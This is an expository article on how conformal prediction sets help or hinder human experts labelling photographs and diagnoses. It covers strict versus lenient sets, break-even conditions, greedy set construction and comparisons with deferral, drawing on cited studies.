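A longer list of labels could have the same effect. Suppose someone is right 90% of the time when they look carefully, whatever the length of the list, but they look carefully only if it raises their chance of being right by at least 50 percentage points. A random guess is right 12.5% of the time with eight labels, so they look carefully, but 50% of the time with two, so they guess. Cutting the list from eight labels to two would lower their accuracy from 90% to 50%, even though the true label was on both lists. The averages from ImageNet16H-PS show the opposite pattern, so this can't be how most people behave in the photograph task. It is more of a worry for tiring, repetitive work in which experts have little reason to check each case.

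If counterfactual monotonicity fails, the system records some results wrongly. In the earlier example, ten of the 60 people who were right with four labels would have been wrong with two, so one in six of the successes inferred for the smaller set would be false. Ten of the 30 people who were wrong with two labels would have been right with four, so a third of the failures inferred for the larger set would also be false. Both errors make smaller sets look better than they are. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, who use the same assumptions to estimate how often strict systems harm experts' answers, advise caution about relying on counterfactual monotonicity in high-stakes applications.

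### The need for true labels

The method also needs the true label after every case. A right answer reveals it, but a wrong answer only rules out one label. Suppose an expert wrongly picks dog from dog, bear and cat. If the true label is bear, the expert would also have been wrong with boat added to the set, but might have been right with only dog and bear. If the true label is boat, the expert would have been wrong with only dog and bear, but might have been right with all four labels. Without the true label, the system can't infer the result for either the smaller or the larger set.

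Wang and Qiao (2026), in *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback*, study a learner in this position, which gets feedback only on whether its choice was correct. After a mistake, it must use an estimate of the true label. In their method, no human expert chooses from the prediction sets. A similar estimate might let a shortlist system keep learning, but errors in the estimate would add to any errors from the monotonicity assumption.

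The photograph task has no such difficulty because the researchers know what each picture shows. In medicine, the true diagnosis may not be known for weeks, or doctors may confirm it only for patients whose first diagnosis seemed doubtful. Those patients would be a biased sample for judging how well each α works. A hospital could avoid both problems by running the method on past cases with confirmed diagnoses, as an exercise for its doctors. Mistakes during learning would then harm no patients, and the main drawback would be the time the exercise takes doctors.

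## Forbidding answers outside the set or only discouraging them

In a strict system, an expert whose list omits the true label is certain to be wrong. A lenient system gives the same expert a chance to be right, so a designer needs a good reason to forbid answers from outside the list. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The prediction set usually contains the true label.
2. When it does, people choose more accurately from the set than from all the labels.
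3. People can't reliably tell when the true label is missing.
4. People who are free to leave the set will therefore give up more right answers than they rescue.

The coverage guarantee ensures that sets usually contain the true label if new cases resemble the calibration cases. The answers in ImageNet16H-PS support the claim that shorter sets help, at least for photographs that are not too easy. An experiment on a different task gives weaker support for this claim.

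In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on their group, they could select one, two, four or all six, and the others were greyed out. The right action was always selectable in the nine rounds that counted. People with one option were the most accurate, because their only selectable action was the right one, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. In the first round, people with six options were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but this gap had almost disappeared by the ninth.

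This may be because of which options Faas and colleagues removed. In the groups with two and four options, they kept the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. A choice model would predict only a small gain from removing the other wrong actions, since few people would have picked them anyway.

Evidence is mixed on whether people can tell when the true label is missing. In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right in the four tasks without complementarity. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), people could ignore the AI's suggestions and search for any label. When the AI suggested a single label that was obviously wrong, they often noticed and looked for a better one. Longer lists seemed to make this harder. When people with conformal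 sets answered wrongly, the right label was on their list 60% of the time, compared with 80% for people given lists of ten labels. However, some of these wrong answers may also have been on the list, so a strict system would have allowed them too.

Researchers also have reasons besides accuracy to prefer strict systems. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez stress that only a strict system gives the designer full control over how often it misleads experts. Straitouri and colleagues add that a lenient system is harder to model, because the theory of choice provides "little guidance" on what people do when they see a set but can still name any label. That strict systems are easier to model is no reason to expect experts to do better with them.

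### The break-even condition

A simple calculation shows when forbidding answers outside the set makes experts more accurate. Let r be the share of missed cases (those whose set omits the true label) that an expert free to leave the set answers correctly. Let l be the share of covered cases (those whose set contains the true label) that the expert gets wrong by leaving the set but would have gotten right by staying in it.

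Changing from a lenient to a strict system gives up αr right answers per case and recovers (1 − α)l. The strict system is therefore more accurate when

(1 − α)l > αr, or equivalently l > αr ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and r = 0.4, the strict system does better when l exceeds 0.02 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1%. The table gives the break-even value of l for other combinations.

| α | r = 20% | r = 40% | r = 60% | r = 80% |
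|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.10 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| 0.20 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

When α is low, even occasional mistakes about leaving the list are enough to make forbidding outside answers the better choice, because sets that contain the true label greatly outnumber those that omit it. Suppose an expert labels 1,000 photographs with α = 0.05, so that 950 sets contain the true label and 50 omit it. The expert leaves the list in 30 of the 50 cases where it omits the true label, and names the right label in 20 of them. The expert also leaves the list in 38 of the 950 cases where it contains the true label, and would have been right in 30 of those by staying. Allowing outside answers therefore loses 30 right answers and gains only 20, even though the expert is 15 times as likely to leave a list that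 omits the true label as one that contains it.

The choice between forbidding and discouraging outside answers also matters less when α is low. With α = 0.01, a lenient system can rescue at most one answer in 100, and the longer lists leave fewer outside labels for people to choose. Both r and l can change with α, so a designer can't assume that rates measured at one α hold at another.

The calculation also changes if the system lets the expert choose freely whenever a set is empty, because those cases are then the same in both versions and should not count against strictness. Suppose α is 0.2 and three-quarters of the missed cases have empty sets. The expert is then restricted to a list without the true label in only 5% of all cases. If r is 40% in those cases, the break-even value of l falls from 10% to 2.5%.

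The condition resembles Campagner and colleagues' rule about right and wrong overrides, but here an expert who stays within the set must still choose from it, and may also choose wrongly. Answering outside a set that contains the true label therefore loses a right answer only if the expert would otherwise have picked that label.

### The experiment with an "Other" option

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested both versions with the same photographs and prediction sets. In the lenient version, the instructions encouraged participants to choose from the set, but participants could choose "Other" and name any remaining label. Each version had its own consent form, so different people probably took part in each.

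The strict version was more accurate at every competitive value of α, meaning every value at which the system performs well enough to be worth considering. The best strict system in that range therefore beats the best lenient one, even if they use different values of α. This matters because a lenient system might do best with shorter lists, since people can recover from some omissions. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had fixed α in advance for their lenient system, but on these photographs no other value in the competitive range would have made it more accurate than the strict one.

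Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot the accuracy of the two versions but don't state the highest accuracy either one reached. The vertical axis of their graph is labelled from 75% to 87.5%, so the best strict system was probably at most a few percentage points more accurate than the classifier, which was right 84.8% of the time.

The two curves meet at high values of α because most sets are empty and people choose freely in both versions. The curves should also be close at very low values of α, where the sets contain almost every label and people have little reason to answer outside them.

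The strict and lenient curves meet at high α, but this does not mean that people make good use of their freedom to answer outside very short lists. If the system always kept the classifier's top label, the strict version at the highest α would give the classifier's answer, and the lenient version would recommend that answer but let people reject it. The two curves would then meet only if people's rejections were right as often as they were wrong.

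### Why the strict version did better

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by counting how often going outside the set helped or hurt in the lenient version. People correctly labeled some photographs whose set omitted the true label. But they consistently gave more answers from outside sets that contained the true label, and those answers were always wrong.

The wording of this explanation is slightly misleading. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe needless departures as cases in which the set contained the true label and the expert failed, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* repeats this description. Taken literally, it would include experts who picked a wrong label from the set, which a strict system would not have prevented. But the formula printed with the graph and the notes published with the code both define the count as including only answers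 from outside the set.

Even with this definition, the comparison is inconclusive. Suppose a photograph shows a bear, the list contains bear and dog, and someone chooses "Other" and answers boat. This person may have seen nothing that looked like a bear. If the strict system had forced them to choose from the list, they might have answered dog, which is also wrong.

For example, if there were 100 needless departures and 60 rescues, the strict version would win only if more than 60 of the 100 people who left needlessly would have been right when confined to the list. The number might well be lower, since people who leave a list that contains the true label have probably misread the photograph. The count of needless departures is therefore an upper limit on the right answers that the strict version can recover.

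The opposite result would be easier to interpret, because if rescues outnumbered needless departures, the lenient version would be better even if every needless departure had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This assumes that being free to answer outside the set doesn't affect how well people choose within it. It might, because someone who knows that their answer must come from the set may study its labels more closely.

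The direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence than the counts because it doesn't require assuming what people would have done. It uses the answers people gave in the strict version, including those that were wrong even though people had to choose from the list. The counts help explain the result, but the argument for strictness in this task depends on the difference in accuracy.

### Whether specialists would do the same

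The experiment favoured the strict system because the participants had no special training and no information beyond the photograph, and the classifier was more accurate than they were. A specialist who knows a patient's history could have a much higher r. If a specialist rescued 80% of missed cases at α = 0.05 and lost a right answer in 1% of covered cases, a lenient system would be about three percentage points more accurate than a strict one.

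Professional training doesn't guarantee such good judgement. In the clinical studies, clinicians were mostly wrong when they overrode the AI on bleeding risk, which it assessed better than they did, and mostly right when they overrode it on colorectal lesions, which it assessed worse. Forbidding answers outside the set would probably help most where the AI is more accurate than the expert, but these clinicians were responding to single recommendations, not to lists of possible answers.

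Doctors are likely to override a list less often than a single recommendation, because a doctor who disagrees with the AI's first choice can often find their own answer further down the list. The classifier gave the labels outside the list low probabilities, all below 10% in the earlier worked example with α = 0.1. It is hard to say whether doctors who override a list would be right more often than those who override a single recommendation.

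Specialists may also resent the restriction. In the drone experiment, people who could select only one action felt less autonomous than people who could select from two or more, and the difference grew over ten rounds. People with one option also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six did. Conformal prediction often produces sets with one label, so a strict system could have a similar effect over months of work.

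This could eventually affect accuracy. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers who had to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decisions, and some began to manipulate the details to influence the outcome. A doctor who wanted to restore a missing diagnosis might similarly retake an image until the diagnosis appeared on the list. The coverage guarantee would no longer apply, because the new images would not resemble the calibration cases.

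Among people with at least two options in the drone experiment, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate. Faas and colleagues suggest that autonomy may matter for performance, but success at the task could equally have made people feel more in control.

No independent group seems to have replicated the comparison between strict and lenient systems as of October 2026. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that strict systems outperform lenient ones, but offers no new comparison. The evidence therefore still comes from one classifier, one set of photographs and one group of researchers. Lenient lists can also be useful. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed-length lists, who mostly did better than people given no help.

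### Making it harder to leave the list

A system can discourage answers outside the prediction set without forbidding them. The lenient version in the photograph experiment did this by making people select "Other" before they could name a label outside the set. Choosing such a label would have been easier if the system had shown all 16 labels and highlighted the ones in the set. The experiment therefore compared a strict limit with mild discouragement, and how people would have done with complete freedom is unknown.

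An obstacle to leaving the list can make a lenient system better than a strict one only if it deters a larger share of wrong departures than of right ones. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the expert rescued 20 answers and lost 30 by leaving the list. An obstacle that halved both numbers would leave 10 rescues and 15 losses, so the strict system would still be ahead by five answers. An obstacle that preserved 15 of the rescues and only 10 of the losses would put the lenient system ahead by five.

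If experts had to justify answers outside the set in writing, a doctor who knows something the classifier doesn't could easily explain it, while one with only a vague dislike of the list might reconsider. But people can also write convincing reasons for wrong answers, and a busy expert with a good reason may decide that explaining it isn't worth the effort. Faas and colleagues required written reasons after every decision, so their experiment can't show what happens when only answers outside the set need one.

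Researchers in human-computer interaction call deliberate obstacles of this kind friction. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes one type, cognitive forcing functions, which make people reason about a problem before they see the AI's recommendation. These can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but they often make a system less pleasant to use. They also delay the advice itself, whereas a shortlist would need an obstacle to choosing an answer outside it. Someone who has already settled on an answer before seeing the list might be more inclined to go outside it, which could produce more correct answers when the list omits the right one but more errors when the list contains it.

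The system could also wait ten seconds before opening the full list of labels, giving the expert time to look at the photograph again. According to *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), well-designed delays can help people distinguish right advice from wrong. In some work on friction, a moderate amount helped most, because people skimmed when there was too little and found the system burdensome when there was too much.

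*SimClinician* (2025) tests a similar idea with simulated psychologists who review an AI's diagnoses. Requiring them to confirm their decisions reduced one kind of override by two to three percentage points under two of the three policies tested, and added a little time. These figures depend on how the researchers programmed the psychologists, so they are weak evidence about real ones. Fewer overrides would be an improvement only if most of the prevented overrides were wrong. Researchers do not seem to have tested requiring a justification or a delay when real people want to choose an answer outside a prediction set.

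A designer could also vary enforcement from case to case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes "selective friction", in which a yellow flag marks uncertain predictions but leaves the decision to the person. A shortlist system could use the same signal to enforce the list when the classifier's confidence is high and only recommend it otherwise. The rule for empty sets already does something like this in the most uncertain cases.

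A designer can use the break-even condition to make this choice separately for each group of cases. In an earlier example, the sets contained the true label for 95% of clear photographs and 70% of blurred ones. If experts can correctly answer 40% of the cases where the set omits the true label, forbidding outside answers improves accuracy when l exceeds 2.1% for clear photographs and 17.1% for blurred ones. If l is between these values for both groups, the designer might enforce the list for clear photographs and make it advisory for blurred ones.

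This would be a mistake if blurred photographs confuse people as much as the classifier. If experts could correctly answer only 10% of the missed blurred cases, the threshold for that group would fall to 4.3%, and enforcement might be better for both groups. A designer can find out which version works better for each group by randomly assigning cases with known answers to the strict or lenient version and comparing experts' accuracy.

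## Building sets for the team's accuracy instead of coverage

A conformal set always takes its labels from the top of the classifier's ranking. The designer can tune the threshold to make experts as accurate as possible, but this only changes how far down the ranking each set goes. Tuning can't remove a likely label just because the expert often picks it by mistake.

### Leaving out the most likely label

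*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* gives an example of how much this can matter. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a bear, 35% a dog and 25% a cat, and these probabilities are right. If the animal is a bear, the expert picks each of the three labels a third of the time. If it is a dog or a cat, the expert labels it correctly 60% of the time and says bear the other 40%, never confusing dogs with cats.

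When the list holds bear and dog, the expert recognises a bear half the time and a dog 60% of the time, so accuracy is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.41. With all three labels, accuracy is 0.40 × ⅓ + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.49. With dog and cat, the expert always recognises each, so accuracy is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

| Labels offered | Coverage | Right when the true label is offered | Right overall |
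|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Bear, dog | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| Bear, cat | 65% | 54% | 35% |
| Bear, dog, cat | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| Dog, cat | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The best list omits the most likely label, so the expert will be wrong whenever the animal really is a bear. No single threshold can produce this list, because any threshold that includes cat at 25% also includes bear at 40%. A separate threshold for each label could produce it, for example by requiring 50% for bear and only 20% for cat. However, designers normally use separate thresholds to even out coverage across labels, which doesn't depend on which labels an expert confuses.

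The 60% figure also relies on the multinomial logit, which assumes that everyone who would have called a dog a bear says dog once bear is off the list. If some of them said cat instead, the gain would shrink, but the list of dog and cat would still beat the full list as long as fewer than 44% of them did.

### Why the best list is hard to find

A computer can check every possible list when a photograph has 16 possible labels, but 50 labels produce about a quadrillion lists. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* proves that finding the best list is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a large family of well-known problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.

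The proof starts from one of these problems, the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network of people contains k people who all know one another. The proof turns the network into a shortlist problem in which each person becomes a label and all labels are equally likely. The expert guesses evenly among the true label and the labels of everyone that person doesn't know, so the expert never confuses the labels of two people who know each other.

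If everyone on a list knows everyone else on it, the expert is right whenever the true label is on the list, so a list of k people out of n gives an accuracy of k/n. A list that includes people who are strangers to each other can't do better than the largest group of people who all know one another, because the designer can remove people until no strangers remain, without ever lowering accuracy.

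Suppose four labels are equally likely, and the expert confuses bear with dog and bear with cat, but no other pair. When the set contains all four labels, the expert recognises a bear a third of the time, a dog or a cat half the time, and a truck always, for an average accuracy of 58%. If bear is removed from the set, the expert misses every bear but always recognises dogs and cats, so accuracy rises to 75%.

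The general argument works the same way. When the true label is the one with the most strangers on the list, the expert guesses among some number m of labels. Removing that label loses the 1/m chance of picking it correctly, but makes each of the other m − 1 labels easier to recognise. Those gains add up to at least 1/m, so removing the label never lowers accuracy. Finding the most accurate list therefore means finding the largest group of people who all know one another.

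Finding a list that is nearly the best is also hard in the worst case. With L labels, the theorem rules out any fast method that always comes within a factor smaller than L of the best accuracy, unless all those well-known problems have fast solutions too. The proof establishes a slightly weaker result, for factors of L^(1−ε) with any positive ε. A designer can come within a factor of L by offering only the classifier's top label, since its probability is at least 1/L. With 16 labels, that guarantees an accuracy of only about 6%.

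These results concern the hardest possible cases as the number of labels grows. Most photographs may be much easier, so a simple method could still find good lists for them.

### The greedy algorithm

A greedy algorithm builds a list one label at a time and always makes the addition that looks best at that moment. The version in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* uses the classifier's probabilities and a confusion matrix of the expert's unaided answers. It combines them with the logit model to estimate how accurate the expert would be with any given list, and works as follows:

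1. Rank the labels by the classifier's probabilities.
2. Take the top k labels as candidates, starting with k = 1.
3. Starting from an empty list, add the candidate that gives the highest estimated accuracy, even if the estimate is lower than before. Repeat until the list holds all k candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every larger k, up to the full number of labels.
5. Offer the list that had the highest estimated accuracy at any point.

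Suppose the probabilities are 45% for bear, 30% for dog and 25% for cat. The expert always recognises cats but can only guess between bear and dog. The algorithm starts with bear, for an accuracy of 45%. Adding dog would lower this to 37.5%, but adding cat raises it to 70%. Adding dog last lowers it to 62.5%, so the algorithm offers bear and cat, whereas the best conformal list contains all three labels.

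The algorithm continues after a loss because accuracy can dip and then recover as a list grows. In the earlier example of a dip, adding the third label to the first lowers accuracy by about 12 points, but adding it to the first two raises accuracy by about 10. The usual mathematical guarantees for greedy methods therefore don't apply, because they require each addition to help less as the list grows.

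For every case, the algorithm's list is guaranteed to have an estimated accuracy at least as high as that of any conformal list whose score follows the classifier's ranking. This holds because a conformal list of k labels contains the k highest-ranked ones, and the algorithm has already evaluated that list by the end of round k.

However, the guarantee applies only to the estimated accuracy. If the confusion matrix or the classifier's probabilities are wrong, experts could do worse than with conformal sets. Errors may also do more damage here than in a search for a single α, because the algorithm picks the highest estimate separately for each photograph, and some estimates are high only because of errors. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee coverage.

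The greedy algorithm can't find the best list in the example that motivated it. A one-label list has an estimated accuracy equal to that label's probability, so the algorithm always adds the classifier's top label first. In the example that label is bear, so the algorithm never tries the list of only dog and cat. It offers all three labels and reaches 49% accuracy, the same as the best conformal list. It can improve on conformal prediction only by skipping labels further down the ranking.

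### How it did with simulated experts

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* tests the algorithm with only simulated experts, on artificial tasks with ten labels and on the photographs in ImageNet16H. In the artificial tasks, four experts of differing skill worked with classifiers at four levels of accuracy. The table shows results for the strongest and weakest experts, with the best of four conformal scoring rules in each case.

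| Simulated expert | Lists | Classifier 30% | Classifier 50% | Classifier 70% | Classifier 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | None | 28.1% | 48.5% | 69.3% | 88.3% |
| Strongest | Conformal | 34.1% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 94.4% |
| Strongest | Greedy | 36.4% | 60.5% | 82.4% | 95.3% |
| Weakest | None | 21.4% | 30.3% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Weakest | Conformal | 31.6% | 52.5% | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Weakest | Greedy | 34.8% | 56.7% | 78.2% | 93.6% |

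Greedy lists did better in all 16 pairings of expert and classifier, by between 0.9 and 4.8 percentage points. With 50 labels, the gain reached 9.6 points. The greedy lists were larger on average than the conformal ones. But in the pairing the researchers examined most closely, the greedy lists were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the wrong label experts most often mistook for it.

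Coverage was a poor guide to accuracy in these tests. When the strongest expert worked with the weakest classifier, the expert was right more often with greedy lists than with lists from the simplest conformal rule, even though the greedy lists contained the true label less often (50% of the time, compared with 64%).

The gains were smaller on the photographs, where the simulated experts followed a confusion matrix built from real people's unaided answers:

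| Noise level ω | Experts alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal lists | Greedy lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Accuracy varied by nearly a point between random splits of the photographs, and only the gain at the highest noise level clearly exceeds this variation. In both sets of tests, the greedy lists were as accurate as the best lists from an exhaustive search. Photographs like the one in the first example, where the best list omits the top label, must therefore have been rare or made little difference to accuracy.

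The tests favoured both methods. The researchers picked the best α for conformal prediction after seeing the test results, and they gave the greedy algorithm the exact formula that generated the simulated answers. Having the exact formula is harder to reproduce with people, because nobody has one for how a person chooses. When the researchers compared the formula with real answers to conformal sets, it tended to overestimate accuracy, and an error of only a point or two could outweigh the gains on the photographs.

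The real answers in ImageNet16H-PS can't show whether greedy lists help people, because none of its participants saw a list that skips a label. The researchers suggest developing methods that learn good lists from experts' answers without a choice model, by treating each label as a slot machine and each list as a combination of machines.

### Whether people need coverage

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, but it is less clear how a person should use that guarantee. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction sets with accurate probabilities. Someone who wants the best average result can use accurate probabilities to calculate which action to choose. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it.

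Suppose someone knows from experience that half of the animals in a collection are bears, a third are dogs and a sixth are cats. The system, with α set to 0.05, offers dog and cat. The table shows the probabilities the person might assign to each label:

| How the person uses the list | Bear | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Combines it with experience, trusting that it is right 95% of the time | 5% | 63% | 32% |
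| Treats the listed labels as equally likely and rules out the rest | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The second approach is mistaken because the guarantee is only an average. Lists containing only dog and cat may omit the right answer much more than 5% of the time. A person who had seen many such lists along with the right answers could learn how often they do, but would then be relying on that experience instead of the guarantee.

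A strict system rules out every label that isn't on the list but leaves open how people should choose among the rest. A designer can avoid that question by measuring how accurate people are with different lists and using the ones that work best. Hullman and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to a slightly different task or group of experts if nobody knows how people were using the lists.

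They also point to a tension in giving prediction sets to experts. Someone who fully understood how photographs relate to labels would gain nothing from a list, and there is little reason to leave the final decision to someone who knows nothing about this. Lists can therefore help only people with partial knowledge.

The coverage guarantee also doesn't account for information available to the expert but not to the classifier, such as a patient's history. Accurate probabilities from the classifier would have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to replace sets with probabilities.

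Hullman and colleagues suggest that a designer could require a minimum level of usefulness and then maximise coverage, instead of following the usual practice of fixing coverage and then making the sets as useful as possible. In the first example, a designer who required accuracy of at least 45% would offer all three labels, with 100% coverage. One who required at least 55% would have to offer only dog and cat, with 60% coverage.

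Their critique also applies to accuracy as a goal. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but missing a melanoma is usually worse than sending a patient with psoriasis for an unnecessary test. The greedy algorithm optimizes only for accuracy, so its lists could be poor when some mistakes do far more harm than others.

### Sets for cautious decision makers

Prediction sets have a clearer use for someone who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a decision maker who wants the highest payoff that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − α. They prove that if this person knows only the prediction set and its coverage, and α is below 0.5, the best approach is to choose the action whose worst payoff among the labels in the set is highest (the max–min rule).

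For example, suppose a chest X-ray produces a set containing "normal" and "COVID-19". The payoffs below come from one of their experiments:

| Action | If normal | If COVID-19 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The max–min rule chooses additional testing. If the patient had a 90% chance of being healthy, taking no action would have the higher average payoff (9.0 versus 4.4) but would leave every COVID-19 patient untreated.

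Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a cautious decision maker can do as well with a set as with the full probabilities, provided the designer builds the set for that purpose. Such a set depends on the payoffs, and thresholding a score may not be able to produce it. The three-label example showed the same limit of thresholds, although it involved experts' confusions rather than payoffs.

In their X-ray experiment, software that maximised the average payoff took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The cautious method reduced that share to below 10% at α = 0.02, while the average payoff fell by less than 5%. The size of this trade-off depends largely on the payoffs, which the researchers drew up with AI assistance.

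This theory offers little guidance for the photograph task. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, every choice from a list of two or more labels has a worst payoff of 0, so the max–min rule ranks them all equally. Only lists with one label guarantee a payoff. One optimal design would then offer a single label when the classifier is most confident and all the labels otherwise, which amounts to deferral.

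The max–min rule also ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show why this matters to someone who wants to minimise average loss. If the set misses the true label with probability at most α, the worst possible average loss from an action is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside the set)

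where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose a list for a skin photograph contains psoriasis and eczema but not melanoma, and α is 0.05. Treating the patient for psoriasis might cost at most 2 if the list is right but 1,000 if the patient has melanoma, so the worst average loss is 2 + 0.05 × 998, or about 52. Treating the patient as a possible melanoma case might cost at most 10 whatever the diagnosis. A careful doctor would act on a diagnosis that isn't on the list, and a strict system that controlled the treatment as well as the diagnosis would prevent this.

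Wang and Dobriban derive their rule by assuming that coverage holds for each individual case. They then use the rule with ordinary conformal sets, which lack this property, and rely on experiments to show that it still reduces serious mistakes.

Unlike identifying an animal, some decisions change the outcome. For example, a doctor's choice of drug affects how the patient recovers. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives each possible action its own set of likely outcomes. Even if each action's set has 95% coverage, the set for the chosen action may not. Suppose there are two drugs, and whenever a set is wrong, it makes its drug look better than it is. A cautious doctor would then tend to choose the drug with the misleading set, and the chosen set could be wrong in up to 10% of cases. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage for whichever action the max–min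 rule selects.

All three papers assume an ideal decision maker who knows every payoff and follows the rule exactly. Software fills that role in their experiments and could also do so in practice, since the set and the payoffs determine the action. In the photograph task, however, the system depends on a person to see something that the classifier missed. Showing that sets are the best format for an ideal cautious agent doesn't show that they help such a person choose well. Hullman and colleagues propose predicting how accurate people would be under each way of using a set, then comparing those predictions with what real people do.

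## Prediction sets compared with single recommendations, top-k lists and deferral

Conformal sets have simpler alternatives. The system could recommend one label or offer a top-k list, which always contains the k labels the classifier scores highest. It could also defer, labeling some cases itself and leaving the rest entirely to the expert.

The table shows what each design would do with the clear, blurred and murky photographs from the explanation of conformal prediction. The conformal sets use α = 0.2. In the last column, the AI decides a case if it gives its top label a probability of at least 90%.

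| Photograph | Single recommendation | Top-2 list | Conformal set | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | bear | bear, dog | bear | AI answers bear |
| Blurred | bear | bear, dog | bear, dog | expert decides |
| Murky | bear | bear, dog | empty, so any label | expert decides |

The single recommendation is bear for all three photographs, although its probability falls from 93% to 30%. The system could print the probability next to the label, but an expert who reads "bear, 55%" still doesn't learn that dog is the only other plausible label. Hullman and colleagues note that, compared with a single label and a confidence value, a set may better convey that several labels fit the evidence.

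The top-2 list includes the rival label, but it also adds dog to the clear photograph, where dog has only a 4% chance. For the murky photograph, it stops at two labels although all four are plausible. The length of the conformal set changes with the classifier's uncertainty. Deferral gives the expert no help with the blurred photograph, even though the classifier gives very low probabilities to cat and boat.

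A top-k list also gives the designer little control over coverage, because k has to be a whole number. In one task in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, the classifier's top label was right 83.3% of the time, and its top three labels included the true one 95.0% of the time. Conformal sets reached 94.1% coverage with an average of 1.68 labels.

### Deferral as a special case of strict sets

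Deferral is equivalent to a strict system in which every set holds either one label or all of them. If the AI decides a share d of the cases, then

P(right) = d × P(AI right on the cases it decides) + (1 − d) × P(expert right on the other cases)

Every deferral policy is one way of choosing strict sets, so the best strict sets are at least as accurate as the best deferral policy. In the earlier example, where the expert alone is right 70% of the time, the best deferral policy averages 77.7% over the three photographs and the best sets average 82.0%. The whole difference comes from the blurred photograph, where offering only bear and dog raises the expert's accuracy from 70% to 83.1%.

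Conformal sets may still do worse than deferral, because they depend on the classifier's scores and not on what the expert is good at. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of an expert who identifies brain tumours better than the classifier. A good deferral policy would learn to leave tumours to that expert, whereas conformal prediction would give the expert a single label whenever the classifier was confident enough.

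The equivalence also requires a strict system. In a lenient system, the expert can choose an answer outside a one-label set, so the AI has only recommended that label.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person instead proposes a set of labels, which the AI uses to build a joint set. Someone still has to make the final choice from that set.

### Adding deferral to prediction sets

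Babbar and colleagues combined sets with deferral because conformal sets can be too long to be useful. They worked with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. With one common scoring rule, a fifth of the images got more than 15 labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with an extra output, "defer", which it learns to favour for cases the expert gets right.
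2. Remove from the calibration set every case the classifier would defer.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from the remaining cases.
4. For each new case, either defer without suggesting anything or show the prediction set.

If the deferred cases are mostly ones the classifier finds hard, the threshold becomes stricter and the sets for the remaining cases get smaller. At α = 0.1, deferring a fifth of the CIFAR-100 images cut the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. Babbar and colleagues offer a proof that the sets shrink, but they infer a stricter threshold from a higher average score, which doesn't always follow. The sets did shrink in all their tests.

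With deferral, the coverage guarantee applies only to the cases the system doesn't defer. Deferred cases also drop out of the calibration set, so a designer who defers a fifth of cases needs about 25% more calibration data to keep coverage as stable as it would be without deferral.

They tested the combination with 60 people in a lenient system. Everyone labelled the same 15 images. One group saw ordinary conformal sets throughout. The other saw shorter sets for 12 images and, for the other three, was told that the classifier was too uncertain to make suggestions. The group with shorter sets was right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the group with ordinary sets, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations (Cohen's d). On the 12 images where both groups saw sets, the figures were 88% and 81% (d = 0.51), and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

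The researchers chose images that suited their method. The shorter set always contained the true label, and the ordinary set omitted it for all three deferred images. The result therefore shows how much deferral can help when it works, but gives little evidence of how often it would work.

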